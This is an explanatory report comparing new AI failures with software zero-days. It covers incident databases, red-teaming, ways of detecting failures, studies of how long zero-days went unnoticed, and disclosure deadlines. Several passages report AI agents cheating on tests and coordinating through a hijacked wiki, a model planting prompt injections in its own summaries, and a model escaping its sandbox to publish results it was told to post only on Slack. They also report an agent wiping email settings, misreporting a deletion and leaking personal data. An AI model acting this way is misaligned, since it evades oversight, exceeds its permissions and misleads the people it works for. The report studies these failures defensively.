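# Detecting and handling AI failures that have never happened before

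## What a first-occurrence failure is, and why records of past failures miss it

A first-occurrence failure is an AI failure of a kind that no record, test or filter describes when it happens. Developers check their models largely against lists of harms that earlier systems caused, tricks that earlier testers tried, and outputs that a filter should block. A failure on none of these lists passes every check, so people find it some other way, often late and sometimes by luck. Computer security has had the same problem for decades, because attackers sometimes learn of a software flaw before the people who could fix it. Most of the terms below come from that field.

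One small and harmless case began in November 2025, when ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation had flagged the change, and nobody had had any reason to write one that counted those words.

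Once the researcher had named the words, OpenAI had a *signature*, a description of a known failure precise enough to search for or block it. The *undetected period* runs from a failure's first occurrence until someone able to act recognizes it. The *repair period* runs from that recognition until a fix is running on the affected systems. The software counterpart of a first-occurrence failure is the *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Some studies define a zero-day attack as one that exploits a flaw before anyone discloses it, and others as one that exploits a flaw before anyone patches it. The choice of definition changes how long such attacks appear to last.

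"Someone able to act" is hard to pin down in these definitions because different people can discover the same failure at different times. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's *agents* (AI models that act through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account) used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in tests that the company was running on them. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that outsiders did not notice until late August, but *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the wiki's moderators were already deleting pages in June. The posting stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses with links to OpenAI, and the Nightingale Collective, the researchers who documented the case, inferred that staff had found out. The failure therefore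 went undetected for weeks by the moderators, perhaps not much longer by OpenAI, and for over three months by the public. When it began is also uncertain, since one of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that later finds pointed to agent activity before the dates in the original report.

### What incident databases and red-team catalogues hold

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in November 2020, defines an incident as any situation in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm" (McGregor, 2021, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). McGregor modeled it on two older systems. In the first, aviation authorities index accidents and near-accidents together with expert investigations. McGregor partly credits this practice for the safety of flying, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The second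 is computer security's Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives every publicly disclosed flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Each entry in the AI database likewise gathers press and academic reports of one event under one number, with dates, sources and searchable text. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) counted more than 1,200 incidents in the database by October 2025, 279 of them added that year.

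The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. It groups news articles about the same event under an AI-written summary and records the industry, the people affected and the type of harm. It labels the event an incident if harm occurred, or a hazard if harm was only possible.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. Red-team catalogues list methods of attack for testers to reuse, rather than accidents. *SIRAJ* (2025), a method for generating tests of agents, refines its test cases with a fixed table of named strategies, including urgency, emotional manipulation and appeals to authority. A table like this makes tests easy to produce and to repeat on the next model. Testers can also combine its strategies in ways nobody has tried, but the table contains only strategies its makers already knew.

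McGregor's examples show how an entry is supposed to lead to a safeguard. Incident 36 concerns a woman in China whom an automated system shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. An engineer working on a self-driving car finds the entry, realises that a system can mistake a picture of a person for a person, and adds such pictures to the car's safety tests. A product manager planning video recommendations for children finds incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos, and writes requirements to prevent a repeat. Companies also turn their own failures into safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes "novel failures" that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed and that staff saw during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long stretches. OpenAI paused access and built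 what it calls incident-derived evaluations from those failures.

Every version of this chain starts when somebody notices a case and writes it down. The two public collections add a further delay because they depend on published reports. The agents wrote to DseWiki in May and June, but the OECD monitor's entries date from 4 September, when the press had the story. The monitor has two entries for this one event, and both give the wrong date. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says it started in May 2023. Anyone who calculated from these entries how long the episode went unnoticed would be off by two or three years.

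Records of past failures can help developers avoid repeating them, and together they show patterns that no single report contains. Hoffmann identified six routes to harm from more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three involve intent: systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The others are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which deploying a system in a particular setting causes unintended damage. A company that only tests its model for errors would miss several of these.

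There is less evidence that AI incident databases prevent repeat failures than the aviation comparison suggests. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,705 entries from three repositories, using one media article for each. It classified what organisations reportedly did after an incident, but could not establish whether they followed through or whether the response prevented a recurrence. Hoffmann notes that records also miss some harms, because press coverage favours spectacular events and because harms such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships rarely occur as separate events. Early warnings can also fall outside the definition of an incident. The goblins would not qualify because they harmed nobody, although they came from a training fault that could have rewarded something worse.

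### Testing without a list

In open-ended red-teaming, people try whatever occurs to them instead of working from a catalogue. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with a shell and accounts for email and the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers probed the agents and tried to break them, using tactics such as impersonation and pressure. The team excluded weaknesses already documented in models alone, such as inventing facts, and looked for failures that arise when a model has tools, memory and several people giving it instructions.

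They wrote up eleven cases. In the first, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent named Ash emailed it a made-up password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash proposed resetting the whole email account. After she confirmed twice, it wiped its local email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash would have passed an ordinary test for leaked passwords, since it never revealed the password.

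A study like this needs only one example to show that a failure exists. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen, and they also report attacks that the agents resisted. Their findings depended on what twenty people thought to try in two weeks. Popchanovska and colleagues note more generally that red-teaming is good at finding rare, serious weaknesses but may miss broader classes of risk and behaviour that emerges over time. Some failures will appear only among the much larger and stranger population of real users, which is the starting point of *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). Still, open-ended testing can make a failure occur first in a laboratory rather than in public, and once described, it can be catalogued like any other.

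### Three kinds of novelty

Some first occurrences involve a new mechanism. During long tasks, models commonly summarise their work so that a later instance can take over. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports 27 cases during training in which an unreleased OpenAI model wrote summaries that amounted to prompt injections for the later instance. A prompt injection is text that a model receives as material to read but that acts as a command. Defences against it mostly watch for text from outsiders, such as web pages and emails, but here the model itself wrote the text. OpenAI published the case on 16 September 2026 as one of six reports accompanying *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

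A known behaviour can also appear in a new setting. Earlier research had shown that language models are poor at judging what to share with whom, a weakness that leads to indiscreet answers in a chatbot. *Agents of Chaos* describes the same weakness in Jarvis, an agent that managed its owner's mailbox. Jarvis refused a stranger's direct request for a Social Security number, but then handed over the entire email that contained it, along with bank and medical details.

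A known behaviour can also reach a new severity. OpenAI's earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The long-running model kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it was told to post results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and then published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI had wanted this model to be persistent, but tests designed for shorter tasks had not shown how far it would go.

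How new a failure looks depends on how broadly we describe earlier ones. OpenAI called the wiki episode an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, which is fair if the description is as broad as "agents cheat on tests". But that description is too broad to use in a web search for such an episode. A precise enough one would have had to mention abandoned wikis, and no one had reason to write that before the summer of 2026.

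### Signatures, anomalies and specifications

Methods for catching failures differ in what they compare behaviour with. A bank that wants to stop thieves from using its customers' payment cards can try every method.

*Signature detection* compares events with descriptions of known failures. For example, a bank keeps a list of stolen card numbers and of shops that exist only to launder money, and it blocks every match. This is fast, and the bank can always explain why it blocked a payment, but it misses a thief who uses a new trick. Signatures also have to be written carefully. When OpenAI widened its search for a model's verbal tic from goblins to other creatures, it found that raccoons and pigeons were part of the tic, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

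*Anomaly-based detection* flags behaviour that departs from a baseline learned from past or comparable behaviour. If a customer usually buys groceries in Leeds, the bank queries four televisions bought in Lima at three in the morning, even if nobody has seen this kind of fraud before. But the method can also flag an honest customer on holiday and miss a thief who buys groceries in Leeds. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that a detector flags. If the bank queries three of every thousand honest purchases, the rate is 0.3%. This differs from the share of alarms that prove false, which can be far higher when fraud is rare.

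*Specification-based detection* flags or blocks behaviour that breaks a written statement of what is allowed. The customer sets the card to refuse foreign payments and anything above £200. The television purchases break both rules, so the bank can block them without any purchase history, however original the thief's method. A fraudulent domestic payment of £150 still goes through, as does any other abuse the rules permit. The rules also block the customer's own purchase of a new refrigerator, because it costs more than £200.

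A baseline would have been easy to set on DseWiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the decade before agents left roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A rule that agents under test may read the web but not write to it would have caught the first post. Signatures became useful only after the Nightingale report, and then they worked within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the report's data to his own AI agent and had it look for the odd names and recurring phrases that the OpenAI agents had used. This is *retrospective search*, which means going back through stored records for earlier cases once a failure's signature is known. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his volunteer group found 14 or more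 websites with likely agent activity, much of it unconfirmed. The volunteers had only public posts, but a developer can search *transcripts*, the stored records of a model's inputs, stated reasoning, tool calls and results.

### Where the comparison with software may break

A zero-day is a defect in code that an engineer can usually reproduce, trace to specific lines and remove by changing them. A model's failure may instead be a tendency that appears in only some runs and has no single line of code to repair. When OpenAI replayed tasks on which its long-running model had misbehaved, it noted that the model would not necessarily attempt the same thing again, partly because of randomness. A rerun without the failure is therefore weak evidence that the problem has been fixed.

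The goblins show what repair can involve. OpenAI traced them to a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers higher when they contained creature words. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit also spread to answers given without that personality, probably because later training reused text the model had written. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool. It is hard to say exactly when this repair period ended.

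*Coordinated disclosure* is the security custom of telling a system's maker about a flaw privately and publishing after an agreed delay, with the expectation that the maker can use the delay to prepare a fix. The delay is less useful for a tendency with no known cause. Pearl notes that under its reporting framework, OpenAI instead aims to publish soon after a behaviour is observed, whether or not the company has explained or mitigated it.

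The comparison holds better for the software around a model. Ash lacked a tool for deleting email, and a developer can add one. The weakness that the long-running model found in its sandbox was an ordinary vulnerability that could be patched in the usual way. Such a patch doesn't change the persistence that led the model to find the vulnerability. OpenAI worked on that separately, with further training and a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it.

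## How long software attacks ran before anyone knew

Researchers can work out how long an attack went undetected only once it has been discovered, using whatever records survive. Two researchers at the antivirus company Symantec were the first to do this on a large scale for zero-day attacks. Earlier work relied on patch dates and post-mortems of single incidents, because data about an attack usually becomes available only after its discovery.

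### Searching old downloads for attacks

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, describe the search, which they had first presented at a conference the year before. Symantec's customers could agree to let their antivirus software report every program file they downloaded, harmless or not. The reports began in February 2008 and grew to 32 billion, covering about 300 million different files on 11 million Windows computers. The search had four steps:

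1. Bilge and Dumitraș took known flaws from a public database that gives the date when each one became public. They looked up each flaw in Symantec's online catalogue of threats to find the names of viruses and worms that exploited it, and discarded generic names such as "Trojan horse" by hand.
2. They looked for those names in a log of 225 million antivirus detections on 9 million computers, which ran from December 2009 to August 2011. For each malicious file they noted its *hash*, a short string computed from the file's contents that works as a fingerprint.
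3. They searched the download reports for the same hashes and noted when each file first appeared.
4. They compared that date with the date when the flaw became public. If anyone had downloaded the file earlier, they counted a zero-day attack.

Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* identifies 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Security analysts had previously known only seven of these as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and about 30 months before the flaws became public, with an average of 312 days and a median of eight months.

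The 30-month case involved a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. The flaw is famous because Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, exploited it. It became public on 17 July 2010, but other malicious software had already been using it for more than two years.

Fifteen of the 18 flaws led to attacks on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which helps explain why nobody noticed. But the Conficker worm also went undetected for more than two months, even though it infected about 370,000 machines in that time.

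The 312 days only approximate the undetected period, because its start and end are both uncertain. An attack may have started on computers outside the sample, or before the records began. For a flaw disclosed in December 2008, the search could find at most about ten months of earlier attacks, and the 30-month attack goes back to roughly the start of the records. Bilge and Dumitras therefore treat their durations as lower bounds. They also end each duration at public disclosure, although the software's maker may have known about the flaw sooner. They cite earlier research in which 80% of the flaws from 2007 had been discovered more than 30 days before disclosure. Some of the 312 days may therefore belong to the repair period.

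After the 18 flaws became public, the volume of attacks exploiting them grew by up to 100,000 times, and the number of malicious file variants rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day. The variant count measures different files rather than victims, and an attacker can repackage one exploit as many files. Bilge and Dumitraș doubted that repackaging alone could explain so large an increase, and thought it more likely that other criminals were reusing exploits that had proved to work. Criminals also watched for new disclosures, and 42% of the flaws first exploited after disclosure came under attack within 30 days. Making a flaw public gives defenders a signature but also shows attackers where to look, so the harm depends heavily on how soon users get a patch.

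### How long a flaw stays secret

A secret flaw can also go unused. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, obtained records of 207 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from a group that kept such flaws secret. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records covered 2002 to 2016 but left out another 20 to 30 exploits because of operations under way at the time.

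Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching the web for any sign that outsiders had found it. They classed 83 of the 207 as publicly known and 79 as still unknown. Programmers had removed another 21 from current versions while rewriting the code, apparently without realising they were security flaws. The analysts could not classify the remaining 24.

To estimate how long a flaw stays secret, Ablon and Bogart used 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were known to be either secret or public. They borrowed *Kaplan-Meier estimation* from medicine, where it accounts for patients who are still alive when a study ends. If BUSBY had found an exploit three years earlier and it was still secret, it counted as having lasted at least three years. Dropping such exploits, or treating their lives as over, would have made the estimate too short.

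On this estimate, a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. To calculate an average, the researchers had to extend the curve beyond their data, which they did by assuming that the risk of exposure stays constant.

RAND's average of 6.9 years and Symantec's 312 days are compatible because they measure different periods. RAND counts from when a researcher privately finds a flaw, while Symantec counts from when a malicious file reaches somebody's computer. RAND's figure can therefore include flaws that nobody ever uses in an attack. One group of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits went unused.

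In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a practitioner named Brown put the shelf life of exploits lower than RAND did, with an average closer to one year and a maximum of three. A small group in RAND's data is closer to Brown's figures. BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of those became public after an average of 521 days. Exploits that people sell may be easier to find, or more people may know about them, but nine cases are too few to tell.

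### How often someone else finds the same flaw

A secret software flaw is more dangerous to the software's users if someone else can easily find it, because that person may be an attacker. Ablon and Bogart estimated this risk by imagining an organisation that checks its stock of secret flaws at regular intervals and discards any that have become public. The median loss was 5.76% of the stock with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, 40% of the flaws became public.

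In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rates by counting duplicate reports. When two people independently report the same flaw to a software maker, the maker's records may show both reports. They examined 2,679 flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

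These figures come from an October 2017 revision. The original, published that July, wrongly counted some Chrome flaws that Google's automated testing system had reported twice. The corrections lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

OpenSSL's rediscovery rate was only 3.5%, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project's records are known to be incomplete. Its best-known flaw, Heartbleed, had been in the code for years when Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. The records credit only Mehta, so Heartbleed does not count as a rediscovery.

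The two teams sampled different flaws. Skilled researchers had chosen BUSBY's flaws to turn into working exploits, and about 60% were in closed-source software, mostly from Microsoft. Herr and colleagues studied open-source projects and included any serious reported flaw, whether or not an attacker could easily use it. Figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, suggest that this difference matters. Researchers rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in Bugcrowd's most severe class, but 28.1% in the next class down. If the most valuable flaws are harder to find, a stock of working exploits should lose fewer to rediscovery each year than a broader set of flaws would.

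The teams also counted different events as rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart counted cases where a secret flaw became public. Herr and colleagues counted cases where someone reported a flaw to the maker a second time. These reports usually came before a patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw that everyone knows about. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr's team that the window for a second report could be as short as seven days. Criminals have no reason to report flaws, so duplicate reports probably understate rediscovery. But some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect more rewards, which inflates the count.

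Neither method can show how often one government's secret flaws are also another government's. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, this is the question that most concerns critics of official secrecy. (The VEP is the process by which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw.)

The choice of rate affects how likely a flaw is to stay private. If someone else finds a share *r* of secret flaws every year, and the risk never changes, a flaw has a (1 − *r*)³ chance of staying private for three years. At 5.76% a year, that chance is 0.9424³, or about 84%.

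| Data | Yearly rate | Chance of staying private for three years |
|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's exploits, median year | 5.76% | 84% |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 71% |
| All four open-source projects | 12.7% | 67% |
| Firefox | 14.0% | 64% |
| Android | 21.9% | 48% |

The 84% is hard to reconcile with RAND's own survival estimates. If a quarter of the flaws were public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07, between 50% and 75% must still have been secret after three years. If the risk of disclosure were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would leave 65% secret after three years, with about 13.5% of the remaining secret flaws becoming public each year. A steady yearly rate of 5.76% would imply an average life of about 17 years.

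Two choices behind the 5.76% figure probably explain much of this mismatch. The figure is a median of yearly rates that varied widely (standard deviation 6.79 percentage points), so a few years with high rates hardly affect it. It also includes flaws that had vanished in code rewrites or whose status was uncertain, which the survival analysis left out. The survival estimate is the better guide to how long a flaw stays secret, and it brings RAND's result much closer to that of Herr and colleagues than the headline figures do.

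The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. If the risk falls after that, a flaw that goes its first few months without being rediscovered is less likely to be found later than the table implies. But people also stop reporting duplicates once a patch appears, which would produce the same pattern even if the risk stayed constant.

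### Google's yearly counts

More recent figures give the number of exploited flaws, not how long they stayed secret. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google counts flaws attacked before a patch was available, while Bilge and Dumitraș counted only those attacked before public disclosure. A flaw disclosed on Monday, first attacked on Tuesday and patched on Friday would therefore count only under Google's definition.

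Symantec's analysts listed between 8 and 14 zero-days a year from 2008 to 2011. Higher counts since then are weak evidence that such attacks have become many times more common, because different people made them using different definitions. Better detection can also raise a count. Google's total for mobile devices rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because researchers uncovered more complete attacks, some of which chained together three or more flaws.

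A falling count is no easier to interpret. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think that browsers have become harder to attack and that attackers have become better at hiding.

Google is most cautious about its count for *edge devices*, such as routers and security appliances, which stand between an organisation's network and the internet. Most of these devices lack the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. Google counted 14 zero-days in them in 2025 and warns that the true number is probably higher. The missed zero-days are unlikely to be random, because state espionage groups favour networking and security equipment, where they can stay unseen for a long time.

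The same researchers expect AI to help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster in 2026. The rediscovery rates from 2017 may therefore be too low for today. Herr and colleagues had already pointed out that different people can find the same flaw by running the same widely available tool.

### The attacks that nobody found

The Symantec and Google figures include only attacks that were eventually discovered, which can make the average too short. Suppose ten attacks begin on the same day, and five are discovered after one year and five after ten. The true average is five and a half years, but a researcher who looks back after four years will know of only the five short attacks and calculate an average of one year.

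Ablon and Bogart could reduce this bias because BUSBY's records of its own exploits included the ones nobody else had found. Nobody has a similar record of attacks by strangers.

Attackers' goals also affect which attacks come to light. In late September 2025, Google began tracking a group that was emailing executives at many organisations, claiming to have stolen data from their Oracle business software. Investigators then traced the use of a zero-day back to at least 9 August, and suspicious activity to 10 July. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, which a spy who copied the same data would have no reason to do.

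The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate roughly how many zero-days both missed. Symantec's analysts listed 43 zero-days for 2008 to 2011. Of the 18 that Bilge and Dumitraș found automatically, analysts had already recognised seven, or 39%. If analysts had recognised the same share of all zero-days, the total would be about 110. Bilge and Dumitraș suggest only that there were perhaps more than twice as many as people had thought.

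This estimate could be well off, since the automated search could not detect some kinds of attack that analysts could. It also leaves out any flaw that never became public, because both searches depended on eventual disclosure.

### What a retrospective search needs

Bilge and Dumitraș could date these attacks because Symantec had stored reports on ordinary downloads for years, before anyone knew which ones would matter. If the company had kept only reports on files that its antivirus software flagged at the time, it would have lost the earliest traces, because the software had no signatures for the malicious files until analysts had studied them and tied them to a flaw.

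Even with both, the search missed about eight zero-days a year that Symantec's analysts knew about. Some attacks used web pages or documents, but the stored reports covered only program files. Some malware changed its code each time it was copied, so its copies had different hashes. Some attacks had so few targets that they may never have reached a computer in the sample.

If a router keeps no logs, investigators can't search for past attacks even with a perfect signature. Stored AI transcripts can be searched, but a signature is hard to write because a model can misbehave in the same way in many different words. A signature as exact as a file hash would miss most cases.

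## What happens after discovery: disclosure deadlines and the patch backlog of 2026

When someone finds a software flaw and reports it to the developer, the undetected period ends and the repair period begins. In 2026, AI models found serious flaws much faster than people could check and fix them. In November, two of the teams that report such flaws responded by giving developers less time before publishing the details.

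### Deadlines before publication

Coordinated disclosure usually comes with a deadline, because a software maker that faces no publicity can leave a flaw unfixed for years. From 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, followed a rule called "90 + 30". A company had up to 90 days to fix a flaw. If it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a similar rule for flaws that the company's Claude AI models find. Anthropic disclosed a flaw after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if the patch came sooner.

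Project Zero changed its disclosure rule on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now publishes the details of a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The limit is 90 days at first, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a company that patches a flaw on day 47. The details come out on day 90, so users have 43 days to install the patch, compared with 30 under the old rule. If the company patches on day 90, users have no time to install the patch before the details come out, whereas the old rule gave them 30 days. Once the limit falls to 60 days, a patch on day 47 will leave users 13 days.

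Anthropic followed three days later. For reports made from 1 January 2027, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a disclosure deadline of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. The wait after a patch falls from 45 days to 30. The policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension if the maintainers (the people who look after the software) are making progress. Both teams aim for seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

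The main argument for short deadlines is that secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw, which both teams think AI has made more likely. Anthropic reports that flaws are being rediscovered more often but gives no figure. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details after a patch achieves little. Fixed dates also save work. Project Zero often had to write to a company several times to agree whether a single flaw was fixed, and it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

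The main objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to attackers. In Symantec's data, attacks on some flaws grew up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. Software makers whom Project Zero consulted also said that a tight deadline may push them to fix the reported flaws before more dangerous ones they learned about in other ways, and that a company that can't meet the deadline may stop trying. Some repairs, such as changes to a technical standard or to the software in a power station, take longer than a month whatever the incentive. Project Zero has made only five exceptions in 12 years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

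Anthropic gives maintainers less time to fix worse flaws, while Project Zero sets the same deadline for all flaws. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it, only how much damage they can do. That is true, but the expected harm from waiting is the likelihood multiplied by the damage, so severity still matters when setting a deadline. Her stronger point is that Project Zero reports only serious flaws. Anthropic's programme also reports minor ones, and maintainers with too many reports need to know which to fix first.

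### Anthropic's backlog

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and companies build their own products on them.

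Anthropic publishes a running count of what happened to the open-source findings. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced, before anyone checked it. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the candidates they receive, judge how serious each one is, and write reports for the maintainers. The figures below are for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
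|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

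Up to 4,147 of the 6,009 findings that the outside firms confirmed had not reached a maintainer, although some of these were probably flaws that somebody else had already reported. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, but 63% of them skipped the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. Dividing the reports by the confirmed findings gives 85%, which therefore overstates the share of confirmed findings that Anthropic had passed on.

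The 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could reach the code. The firms also concentrated on findings that looked serious, so the rate may not hold for the roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed or received.

"Patched" means the maintainers have released a fix. Many users may not have installed it, so the repair period may not be over even for these 629 flaws.

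### Six months of patches

Anthropic's first update, on 22 May, counted 23,019 candidates, so the total grew by 65% in less than six months. Most of the other May figures cover only flaws of high or critical severity, while the November figures cover all severities. By the May update, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as both real and high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14.2%).

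Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well inside the 90-day window, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Several had asked the company to slow down. The first reason should have mattered less by November, yet still only 12.4% of reported flaws had been patched. That could be partly because Anthropic kept sending new reports and maintainers may leave minor flaws until later. But maintainers are also overloaded, as the slow rate of repair shows. Anthropic's count of patches rose from 421 in late August to 629 on 2 November, or about three a day. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years.

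Anthropic also wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only completed patches, it has the same bias as an average of discovered attacks, because it leaves out the 455 serious flaws that were still unpatched.

Organisations that fix their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool built on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. These organisations don't have to persuade a stranger that a report is genuine, and they can pay staff to work on it.

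The backlog also undermined Anthropic's deadline. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after 90 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension protects users from the sudden publication of many unpatched flaws, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequences have less reason to take the next one seriously.

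### What critics found and what the hashes prove

The security writer Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2017 study of rediscovery, criticized the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He welcomed the discoveries but wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The small number of patches in May is weak evidence of anything suspicious, since so many of the reports were recent. His complaint about the missing details is stronger, because outsiders could not check the findings without them.

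Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hashes, the kind of short fingerprints that Bilge and Dumitraș used to match malicious files. Before reporting a flaw, the company writes a structured document with the project's name, the flaw's location, a technical description, steps to reproduce it and the model's severity rating. It publishes only the document's hash, which is of no use to an attacker. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can check that it hasn't been altered by computing the hash again, since changing a single character would produce a different hash.

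A match therefore proves that Anthropic had written exactly that description by the time the hash appeared in public, but not that the flaw is real, serious or new. The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. Outsiders also can't learn much from hashes whose documents remain secret, or from candidates that were never entered in the ledger. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, less than a fifth of the number of candidates.

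In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026) used the ledger to check Anthropic's claims after an update in late August. He found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, compared with 421 on the dashboard. The wait between patching and disclosure could explain part of the gap, if the ledger marked a flaw as fixed only once its details were public. He also found that maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is a drawback of letting findings queue.

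His most useful evidence is on severity. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In May, the outside firms had also rated findings as less severe than Claude did. Maintainers who sort their reports by Claude's ratings would therefore treat too many as urgent.

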